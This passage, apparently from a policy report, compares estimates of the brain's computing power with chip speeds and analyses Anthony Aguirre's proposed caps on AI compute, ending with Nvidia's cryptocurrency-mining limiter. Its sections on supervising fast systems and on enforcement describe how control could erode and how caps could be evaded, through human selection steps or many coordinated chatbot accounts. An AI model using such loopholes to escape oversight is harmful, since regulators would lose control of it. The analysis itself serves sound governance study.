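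### Scaling up from part of the brain

Another method, which Carlsmith calls functional, starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The best-known example comes from Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took its job to be detecting edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection:

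1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec wrote this as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* gives his figure as 100 MIPS, a million times too low.

Moravec tested his estimate against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that share, so the test shows only that the numbers are not absurd.

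The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different light levels. Carlsmith estimates that recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to model the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The factor for scaling from the retina to the brain is also uncertain, ranging from 1,000 to a million depending on whether one compares volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The network models therefore imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, while Moravec's retina figure implies 10^12 to 10^15.

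Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the region that processes what the eyes see, which he sets out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). A network that recognises objects in pictures uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. In his middle case, fully human performance takes 100 times as much, and the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain:

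10^12 / 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

10^12 / 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

More extreme assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The overlap with the mechanistic range is only weak support for these estimates, because Carlsmith calls the two main inputs "very made-up". The engineer Eric Drexler compared several AI programs with the brain regions that do similar work and concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

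### Limits from energy and communication

Physics offers a rough upper limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

An ideal computer running on the brain's power could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, about 10^21 if each erased eight, and about 10^19 with the multiplier designs in today's chips. These figures don't strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because the brain may not do anything like floating-point arithmetic, and a computation can in theory erase very few bits. Still, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

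The last method estimates the brain's computing from its capacity to move information. Processors sit idle when data arrives too slowly, so a well-designed system should balance computing and communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that communication must be valuable to the brain, since the brain devotes so much energy and mass to it. AI Impacts estimates that the brain performs between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 steps per second, counting every pulse through a synapse as one step in a network. Supercomputers do 500 to 600 FLOP for each such step, and the same ratio would put the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

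Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, used the same general method and got a figure 100 to 3,000 times lower. He thought the brain moves information no better than Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip with a peak of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

### Matching the brain's performance or copying the brain

Researchers disagree partly because they are estimating different things. Moravec wanted a machine that could do what people do. His figure allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he expected efficient programs to imitate the combined effect of thousands of neurons at once.

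The inventor Ray Kurzweil has given different figures for different purposes. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, a figure he also cites in Edge's *The Singularity*. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, puts all human brains together at about 10^26 calculations per second, or roughly 10^16 per brain. The same book gives lower estimates of 10^14 and 10^15, scaled up from programs that imitate parts of the brain, and an upper estimate of 10^19 for simulating a particular person's personality.

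Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom went further toward copying in their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. They studied whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. They multiplied the number of parts by the operations per part and the number of time steps per second, at several levels of detail:

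| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Pulses of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part of a neuron | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 |

These figures are rough. Carlsmith noticed that the inputs for the second row (10^15 connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps per second) give 10^19, not 10^18. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, participants mostly expected the necessary level of detail to be between the second and fourth rows, so even these experts disagreed by a factor of ten million.

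Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to explain how copying a brain differs from matching its performance on tasks. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second applies only to performance on tasks, so it cannot be used to estimate how many people a computer could emulate.

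### Newer estimates

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. They estimated the requirements for two example models, one with very simple neurons and one with five-part neurons governed by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. If the computer updates every part at each time step, simulating a human brain with either model would take a large cluster, but one within the capacity of xAI's 100,000 H100s. Updating synapses only when a pulse arrives would cut the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Neither model could form new memories, because both omit lasting changes in synapses.

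The time step explains much of the gap between these figures and Carlsmith's. Zanichelli and colleagues use a typical step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 updates per second. For 10^15 synapses, that means 10^19 updates per second, which is 10,000 times Carlsmith's middle figure, before counting any complexity in the neurons.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates the brain's capacity at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies about 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations each, repeated 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. That is the highest rate at which a neuron could fire, so the estimate is comparable to a chip's theoretical peak. At one pulse per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for the average rate, the same formula gives only about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The paper describes a second method as equivalent to the first, but it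 gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than three times the top of the first range.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) expresses the world's computing capacity in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 FLOP/s, with a range from 10^15 to 10^17. Sharma presents the unit as a rough yardstick and does not claim that this much computing reproduces a mind. The range is narrower than the evidence justifies, since Carlsmith finds figures as low as 10^13 plausible and suspects that his own range is more likely too high than too low.

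### Converting computing speed into brains

The table shows three computer speeds from earlier sections, all at 16-bit precision, divided by the low end, middle and high end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range of brain estimates. Each result is a number of brains.

| Computing speed | Brains at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brains at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 (about 10^15) | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
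| US threshold for rented chips, 2026 (7.5 × 10^17) | 75,000 | 750 | 7.5 |
| US reporting threshold for clusters, 2023 (10^20) | 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Depending on the estimate, the cluster could thus match as many brains as there are people in a village or in a very large city. If matching a brain required the 10^22 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom give for simulating its detailed electrical activity, the same cluster would have 1% of the computing power needed for one brain.

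The range widens further depending on the numerical precision of the operations counted. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, one Nvidia R200 chip equals four brains in 16-bit operations and 35 in 4-bit operations. The 2025 architecture paper's estimate is in 64-bit operations, of which an H100 performs 67 trillion per second, so matching one brain would take between 1,300 and 93,000 H100s. Using Carlsmith's middle estimate and the chip's 8-bit speed, one H100 equals two brains.

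These are also peak speeds. By the middle estimate, an H100 at 40% utilisation performs 40% as many operations per second as a brain, and one that generates text for a single user performs less than 1%. Sharma allows for this by using an efficiency well below the chip makers' figures, and estimates the world's AI computing in 2024 at between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Across Sharma's range for the brain, that equals between 18,000 and 11 million brains.

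Dividing a cluster's computing speed by an estimate for the human brain also doesn't show how many minds the cluster runs. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s to estimate how many AI systems with human-like traits future chips could run, but notes that one model on one cluster might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. For a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s, the division gives 100,000 whether the cluster runs 100,000 separate assistants or one very large system.

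### From operations to abilities

The brain comparison is most misleading when people take equal speed to mean equal ability. Moravec pointed out that it also fails badly when a person does a computer's work. He estimated that the brain is equivalent to a computer running 10^14 instructions per second, but a person carrying out a computer's instructions manages less than one per second. A single number cannot capture the different strengths of brains and chips.

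Software matters at least as much as speed. Moravec predicted that hardware for human-like robots would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and it did. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022 for $1,600 (less than $1,000 in 1998 money), does more than 3 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits. But in 2022 no program could do everything a person can, on that card or any other computer.

The brain estimate can also be too high if better software needs fewer operations for the same task. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Writing 50 tokens a second, faster than anyone types, takes about 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. One of his examples of a human task was reading a description of a complex software problem and writing working code within an hour, which AI systems now do routinely. People are still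 better at some other tasks, so this does not show that 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for everything the brain does.

Memory can require far more chips than arithmetic does. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. Storing that much takes 1,250 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of fast memory, although a tenth of one H100 would supply his 10^14 operations per second. Sharma's memory figure is ten times higher and would fill 12,500 H100s. Language models can be useful with much less, but a limit on FLOP/s alone does not cover memory, which may turn out to be scarcer than arithmetic.

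Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. A conversion based on peak FLOP/s therefore overstates the capability of each new generation of chips a little more than the last. They consider memory and links, rather than arithmetic, the main hardware obstacle to simulating a mammal's brain, but see the shortage of data for building the models as a more fundamental limit.

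All these figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith's example is an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that he gives no estimate of the computation needed to train a brain-like model. (It also gives his range as 10^15 to 10^21, which leaves out the lower half of the range he finds plausible.) The computation a brain does as a person grows up is weak evidence of the training a machine would need, because a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a person's first 30 years come to about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold.

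### Why a rough comparison can still help

Still, the brain is the only working example of a system with the full range of human abilities, and most other reference points for a speed limit are unrelated to ability. The estimates also come from several kinds of evidence: counts of synapses, the performance of vision programs and the energy neurons use to fire. Many fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, although this agreement is weaker than it looks. Carlsmith notes that most published mechanistic estimates use the same basic multiplication, so a flaw in that approach would affect all of them.

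Some conclusions hold across the whole range of estimates, from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second per brain. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s performs at least as many operations per second as 1,000 brains. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 performed a few times 10^12 calculations per second, fewer than one brain.

If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, about 100 H100s would match its operations per second, a thousandth of the number that would have reached the US reporting threshold. Even meeting Sharma's memory figure would take only an eighth of the threshold number. If these estimates are anywhere near right, a government that watched only the largest clusters could miss a system able to do everything one person can. A more precise figure would not change this, and *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* likewise argues that settling the number matters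 less for governance than people might expect.

Brain estimates are much less useful for deciding what speed is safe. Carlsmith compares his task to planning a brick bridge by studying an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, if the brain's abilities take no more than 10^15 FLOP/s, a computer above that speed could match them with the right software, but a slower one might too.

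## Anthony Aguirre's proposed ceiling on running AI systems

Anthony Aguirre has proposed a speed limit on running AI systems, whereas the US speed limits all apply to hardware that a company buys, owns or rents. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. In Chapter 8 of his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he asks governments to ban AI systems that compute faster than 10^20 FLOP/s while they run. He would also ban any output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including the training of the model behind it.

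### The two caps

Each cap has a reporting threshold at 1% of its level:

| | Total computing behind an output | Speed while running |
|---|---|---|
| Company must report | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Banned | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

Companies would at first send regulators good-faith estimates of both numbers every quarter, and would later have to attach cryptographic proof of them to every output. According to the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, any cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running, a system that depends on security features in the chips. The bans would start in the United States and spread by treaty. A new international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could then raise or lower the caps.

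The caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human institution. Aguirre also opposes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines expert-level ability, wide scope and the capacity to act on its own. But he calls a limit on computing a "somewhat blunt tool" and says it would have to be quite low to prevent AGI. He relies mainly on legal liability and licensing to prevent AGI. A developer could escape the strictest liability by showing that its system stays below a threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

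Aguirre's speed cap equals the Biden order's reporting threshold for clusters, but the two measure different things. The order counted a cluster's theoretical peak speed, while Aguirre's definition counts the computing that goes into outputs. Of his proposed rules, only the permission requirement for clusters depends on peak speed.

The 2025 caps specify neither a numerical precision nor conversion factors between formats. A footnote equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit arithmetic, but the B200 figure is roughly right only for 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 440 B200s. An earlier version of the essay, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024), had suggested counting in 16-bit operations and agreeing on conversion factors for other formats.

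### Supervising something faster than yourself

Aguirre's main reason for limiting speed is that people cannot supervise a system that works much faster than they do. He asks readers to imagine running a large company. No chief executive can follow everything, but one with the right staff can understand the big picture and make the important decisions. If everyone else worked 100 times faster, each employee would do 800 hours of work, or about 20 working weeks, in an eight-hour day, and the chief executive would have one day to review it.

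Aguirre expects the loss of control to be gradual and mostly voluntary. An advanced system would consistently give good advice, and competitors who followed it quickly would beat those who stopped to check it. Eventually the person in charge would only be clicking "yes, go ahead". This could happen even if the system were perfectly obedient, so learning how to make AI do what its owners want would not remove the need for a speed limit.

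Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. As he roughly states it, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has ways to vary. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the fern would not be in control.

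Under the speed limit in the 2024 version, engineers could still build a large system out of many parts that exchange messages in ordinary language, so that people could check why each part did what it did. Most of the parts could be as fast as any modern program, and only the most powerful and general ones would have to stay near human speed.

The company analogy is persuasive about supervision, but it concerns how quickly a system gets through its work, and FLOP/s measures how much arithmetic the system does. A small model can write very fast with little arithmetic, and a huge one can write slowly with a lot. In November 2024 the chip company Cerebras ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens per second for a single user, about 140 times the speed Aguirre gives for a person. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that comes to:

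2 × 405 billion × 969 ≈ 7.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s

This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the cap and less than a thousandth of the reporting threshold. A system already working more than 100 times as fast as its supervisor, the ratio in Aguirre's example, would have been legal, and its operator would not have had to report its speed.

### From 10^16 to 10^20

The speed cap rose 10,000-fold between versions of the essay, while the cap on total computing rose 100-fold.

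| Version | Total computing (FLOP) | Speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024, as an illustration | 10^25 | 10^16 |
| A later revision, as a worked example | 10^26 | 10^16 |
| March 2025, as a proposal | 10^27 | 10^20 |

In February 2024, Aguirre gave neither limit a value and called them N and M. In a footnote on gaming cards, he used 10 petaFLOP/s (10^16 FLOP/s) as a possible value for the speed limit. Eleven H100s exceed that at 16-bit precision.

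He had a reason for looking at numbers of this size. He put the speed at which an AI system would match human text processing at between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s, based on leaked details of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The leak gave 560 trillion operations per token, and he estimated that keeping up with human thought takes about 7 tokens (roughly five words) per second:

5.6 × 10^14 × 7 ≈ 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

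Aguirre found it interesting that this range agreed with rough estimates for the human brain. He also noted that running at 10^16 FLOP/s for 30 years comes to about 10^25 FLOP, the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. A limit of 10^16 FLOP/s would thus have meant, in simple terms, that no general AI system may run much faster than a person.

The leaked figure, however, is almost certainly a thousand times too high. According to the same leak, GPT-4 used about 280 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, that is 560 billion operations per token, not the leaked 560 trillion. With the corrected figure, GPT-4 needed only about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write at human speed, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, so the agreement Aguirre noticed disappears. A limit of 10^16 FLOP/s would have allowed GPT-4 to run at about 2,500 times human speed.

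The 2025 essay gives much less explanation for its figure of 10^20. Its rationale for the two caps is that total computing is an imperfect stand-in for capability and risk, but one that regulators can measure and verify. Speed isn't part of this rationale. A footnote explains that 10^27 FLOP is more than any developer had used to train a model by then, but no footnote explains the choice of 10^20.

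In a note elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP/s to match human speed. This is the closest the essay comes to giving a source for the cap. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 as a model that reasons at length before it answers. If the cap comes from this estimate, it still corresponds to roughly human speed, but for a system that does far more computing per answer than GPT-4 did.

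Aguirre gives another possible reason for raising the limit in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)*, where he suggests capping computing at about the level developers could manage at the time, or a little higher. The cap fits that description well, since xAI's Memphis cluster had a peak of just under 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits in 2024. The limit may also have risen because it covers more. In 2024 Aguirre wanted to limit how fast a single neural network runs, but the 2025 limit applies to a whole system of "connected neural networks and other software". Such a system needs a higher limit than one network, though he doesn't say that this is why he raised it.

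These explanations lead to different policies as models come to need fewer operations for the same work. Regulators should lower the cap if its purpose is to keep AI near human speed, but keep it unchanged if its purpose is to freeze computing at the level of early 2025.

### Counting the computing behind an output

*Keep the Future Human* defines both quantities through the "compute causal graph" of an output. The graph contains every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. It therefore includes the model's calculations while answering, its training and the preparation of the training data. If another AI system wrote some of the input, the graph also includes the computation used to produce that text, and so on. The count stops where a person has made "a significant change to the input".

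*Output compute* is the total number of operations in the graph. The *inference compute rate*, which the speed cap limits, describes how fast this total grows from one output to the next:

rate = (output compute of the next output − output compute of the last one) / time between them

Suppose a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per token, the figure from the leak. The computation behind each token includes all of the training, but that amount is the same for every token, so it cancels in the subtraction. That leaves 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP every seventh of a second, or 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, as before.

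This accounting closes some loopholes. Developers often train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model's total would have to include the large model's training. A company that adapts an existing model would have to count the original training as well as its own.

The formula gives a less sensible result when the model reads a web page that a different AI system wrote, because that system's training becomes part of the graph. If the training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the output compute jumps by that amount within a seventh of a second. The formula then gives a rate of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP/s, more than a million times the cap, although no chip has calculated any faster. The appendix also describes the rate as the computing "used to produce the next output" divided by the time, which could mean only the computing done since the last output.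 A legal text would need to adopt that reading to avoid the problem.

The cap on total computation has a similar difficulty with training data. Much of the text now on the web came from chatbots, so a developer who trains on it would have to count the computation used to make those chatbots toward the new model's total. Twenty earlier models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP each would use up the entire 10^27 FLOP limit before the new model's own training began. Others have suggested exempting any data that provably existed before September 2021. This would make the accounting manageable but would not help with recent text, and nobody can reliably tell which of that text AI wrote.

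Human involvement also interrupts the count, which a company could exploit. If a developer trains ten models and a person picks the best, only the computation for that model counts, whereas all ten count if a program picks, because its choice depended on all of them. A company could therefore greatly reduce its total by paying someone to make the final selection, or to edit the notes that one AI system passes to another. How well the cap worked would depend on what regulators accepted as a "significant" change.

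### One system or 25,000

On the 2024 figures, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s leaves room for a large number of simultaneous conversations at human speed:

10^20 / (3.9 × 10^15) ≈ 25,000

The number is about 25 million with the corrected figure for GPT-4. If o3 really needs 10^20 FLOP/s to keep up with a person, the number is one. The rest of this example uses 25,000, but the difficulty is the same for any number above one.

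Suppose a company serves 50,000 customers at once from a single cluster, which then runs at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Whether this is legal depends on what counts as the system. Under the definition, compute is counted separately for each output. The customers' conversations are independent, so each output has a rate of 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, far below the cap. But the appendix also says that for a network doing inference at a steady rate, the inference compute rate is approximately the total speed of the cluster. By that approximation, the company is running at twice the legal limit.

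The choice would decide whether the cap affects almost nobody or most of the industry. One full building on the Abilene campus that OpenAI uses would peak at about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If whole clusters counted, a popular chatbot that kept such a building busy could break the law by having too many customers, even if no individual answer took much computing. Such a violation would have little to do with Aguirre's worry about supervision, since each customer would be reading one conversation at an ordinary pace.

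Counting by output fits the purpose better but is harder to check. An inspector can measure a cluster's total speed with a meter, but needs the operator's records to decide which computations could have influenced which outputs. Aguirre wants regulators to assume a connection unless there is a clear reason to believe otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the operator, who might not be able to meet it. Servers process different customers' requests together in batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds up numbers, and the resulting rounding differences sometimes change a word in an answer. Read literally, the definition could therefore include computation for other customers' requests in the count for every answer. To avoid this, regulators would have to count only deliberate exchanges of information.

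The definition treats copies that cooperate as one system. If 25,000 copies of a model design a computer chip together, each reading the others' results, every new output depends on recent work by the whole group. The group's computing therefore all belongs in one graph, and its rate is about 10^20 FLOP/s. Counting the copies together seems right given Aguirre's view that many highly capable systems running in parallel at high speed, and sharing what they learn far more efficiently than people can, would probably amount to a superintelligence.

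A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow a group of 25,000 copies, each working at a human speed of 7 tokens per second. The group would also be impossible to supervise, because together the copies would write about 130,000 words every second, more than a typical novel contains.

Enforcement is difficult because the coordination may happen outside the AI companies' systems. A customer could open 25,000 accounts with one chatbot company, or a few hundred with each of several companies, and pass messages between them from an ordinary office computer. Each company would see only separate conversations. To apply the cap, regulators would need to know who the customers were and what they did with the answers, but the remote monitoring Aguirre has in mind would report how much computing chips do without revealing its content.

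### Long reasoning and teams of agents

Developers now get better answers by running models for longer. In the podcast, the host Gus Docker asks Aguirre whether this undermines limits on computing, since a model with modest training can compensate by using more computation when it answers. Aguirre replies that it makes such limits "a little bit more complicated", because governments have to restrict running models as well as training them. He adds that both still need large amounts of computing, which governments can track.

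The speed cap does not restrict how long a model thinks. A system that works at 10^19 FLOP/s before it answers has the same rate whether it runs for a minute or a week. The cap on total operations limits how long it can run. At the maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, a system performs 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Training counts toward that total, so a system whose training took 10^26 FLOP can run at that speed for about 104 days.

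This matters most for AI agents that work for months and build on their own earlier results, because everything such an agent has done stays in the graph of its next output. An agent running at 10^20 FLOP/s would use up its allowance in under four months, and any further output based on its accumulated work would be illegal. At 10^18 FLOP/s the same allowance lasts almost 30 years. Together the two caps would force fast agents to stop, start afresh or wait for a person to make a significant change, which is a useful safeguard if the person really reviews the work.

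A team of agents shares one allowance if its members use each other's results. Suppose 100 agents each run at 10^18 FLOP/s. While they work separately, each is at the reporting threshold. Once they exchange results, they count as a single system running at the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, and adding one more agent would break the law. An agent that only occasionally reads another's work is harder to classify. If the agents exchange results once a day, the formula gives a low rate for most of the day and an enormous spike when the results arrive. The appendix does not set a period for averaging the rate. Averaging over a day or a week would remove the spike, but would also let a company run a system far above the cap for an hour and leave it idle afterwards.

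### A minimum time between steps

A more direct way to keep AI near human speed would be to require a minimum time between successive computations. For a language model, the natural step to time is one token, because the model normally has to finish each token before starting the next. A minimum of a seventh of a second per token would hold every conversation to the speed that Aguirre gives for human thought, on any chip and at any precision. The Cerebras system, which complies easily with a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, would be about 140 times too fast under this rule.

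Regulators could time visible text with a stopwatch, without entering a data centre. Hidden reasoning would be harder to time, because an outsider cannot see when the model produces each token.

The rule would have to define a step carefully. It could not apply to every operation, since a chip runs more than a billion cycles per second and Llama 3.1 405B needs 126 successive layers of calculation to produce one token. If the step were a token, developers could train models that produce several at once, and some experimental language models already write whole passages in parallel. A company could also use a larger model that accomplishes more in each step, or run more copies, since each of the 25,000 cooperating copies would comply with the limit.

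The two kinds of limit therefore work best together, because the minimum time restricts how quickly one line of thought can proceed and the FLOP/s cap restricts how many can run in parallel. But the minimum time would greatly slow ordinary use. At 7 tokens per second, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would take 24 minutes. Much of that reasoning is harmless work on programming or mathematics, and customers pay extra to get it sooner. Aguirre's FLOP/s cap would interfere much less with such uses, so it would be easier to adopt but less effective against the problem he describes.

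### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Aguirre expects both caps to become harder to maintain. As chips improve, a fixed limit applies to ever smaller clusters and eventually to single chips. In 2024 he cited a study in which the cost of a given level of performance had fallen by about 30% a year, and calculated that a top gaming card could reach 10^16 FLOP/s in a decade or so. At the same rate, a card would take about 35 years to reach 10^20, so the higher cap would not affect consumer cards until much later. Data-centre chips have already made the older cap of 10^16 impractical. One B300 exceeds it at 4-bit precision, and three Nvidia R200s together exceed it at 16-bit.

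Small installations will reach the reporting threshold sooner. If 4-bit operations count, 29 R200s reach 10^18 FLOP/s, and a single rack of 72 would need permission from a remote governor to run.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by making systems below the cap more capable. The same study found that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that if this also holds for the most capable AI systems, a limit on computing "would not be a useful one for very long". At that pace, after about ten years a system running at 10^16 FLOP/s could do what one running at 10^20 FLOP/s did in 2025. Aguirre answers that the international agency could lower the caps, and that if computing stopped being a good guide to danger, governments would have to regulate by risk or capability instead.

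Lowering a cap is much harder than setting one. Few companies would have to give anything up when governments adopted a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, but each later reduction would make existing services illegal. The MTOPS limits of the 1990s only rose, under pressure from companies whose products were about to exceed them.

In the podcast Aguirre also argues that a cap could last because efficiency gains must end somewhere. He estimates that models had become perhaps ten times as efficient since GPT-4 and doubts that anyone will match it with a thousandth of the computing. His evidence is that GPT-4 and the brain use similar amounts, though he says that as a scientist he would heavily qualify the comparison. With the leaked figure corrected, GPT-4 used less than most estimates for the brain, so the brain gives no reason to expect a floor near GPT-4's level. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in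 April 2025, uses about 3 billion parameters per token, roughly a hundredth of GPT-4's number, and does much better than the original GPT-4 in mathematics and programming. It reasons at length to do so, which offsets part of the saving, and it knows fewer facts. A floor may still exist, but it seems to be much lower than Aguirre assumed.

Docker also suggests to Aguirre that the plan is "a gigantic downer" for anyone hoping that superintelligence will cure diseases and explore space. Aguirre responds that scientists can get most of the same benefits from AI tools, only more slowly, and that waiting five or ten years longer for a cure for cancer is better than risking extinction. He points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-4. Specialised systems like this are far below the caps.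 This is a good answer for research that such tools can speed up, but the people who would die during the extra years might weigh the risk differently. Docker works for Aguirre's institute and accepts most of his premises, so the interview is a fairly gentle test of the proposal.

Aguirre also expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He admits that at the national level the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", because the government would gain considerable control over how companies use their chips. He considers this much safer than governments taking over the most powerful AI software by merging with the companies that make it. Monitoring could be limited to how much computing each chip does, without access to models or data. That would be enough to enforce a cap on whole clusters, but capping individual systems would also require knowing which computations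 belong together.

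## Speed limits built into processors

Aguirre's plan depends on chips that need regular permission to keep running. No AI chip on sale holds its own speed below a legal limit, but in 2021 and 2022 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when their owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency ether.

### Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate cards

In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (2021), Nvidia announced that the driver software for its new RTX 3060 graphics card would detect specific features of the algorithm used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and cut the card's hash rate by about half. The Ethereum network paid miners to solve puzzles by rapid guessing, and a card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* gives the normal rate as 40 to 45 million and the limited rate as 20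 to 25 million. Gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards when Nvidia announced the limit, partly because people were using the cards for mining. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for professional miners at the same time.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to three faster models and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* explained that the limit applied only to newly made cards, so existing cards kept their full speed. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, firmware on the new cards did not work with older drivers that lacked the limiter.

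To limit Ethereum mining, Nvidia had to make its graphics cards detect mining rather than cap their FLOP/s. Mining consists mostly of memory reads, about 8,192 bytes for each guess, so an RTX 3080 Ti mining at its full rate of 103 million guesses per second reads about 844 GB/s, or 93% of what its memory can supply. A cap on FLOP/s would have ruined the card for games long before it slowed mining.

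Nvidia said users could not remove the limiter because the driver, the chip and the firmware all checked one another, but miners largely defeated it. Ethereum switched to a system without mining on 15 September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia released a driver without the limit, as PC Gamer reported in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022). In the magazine's test on a closely related cryptocurrency, the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti's rate from 75 million to 103 million guesses per second.

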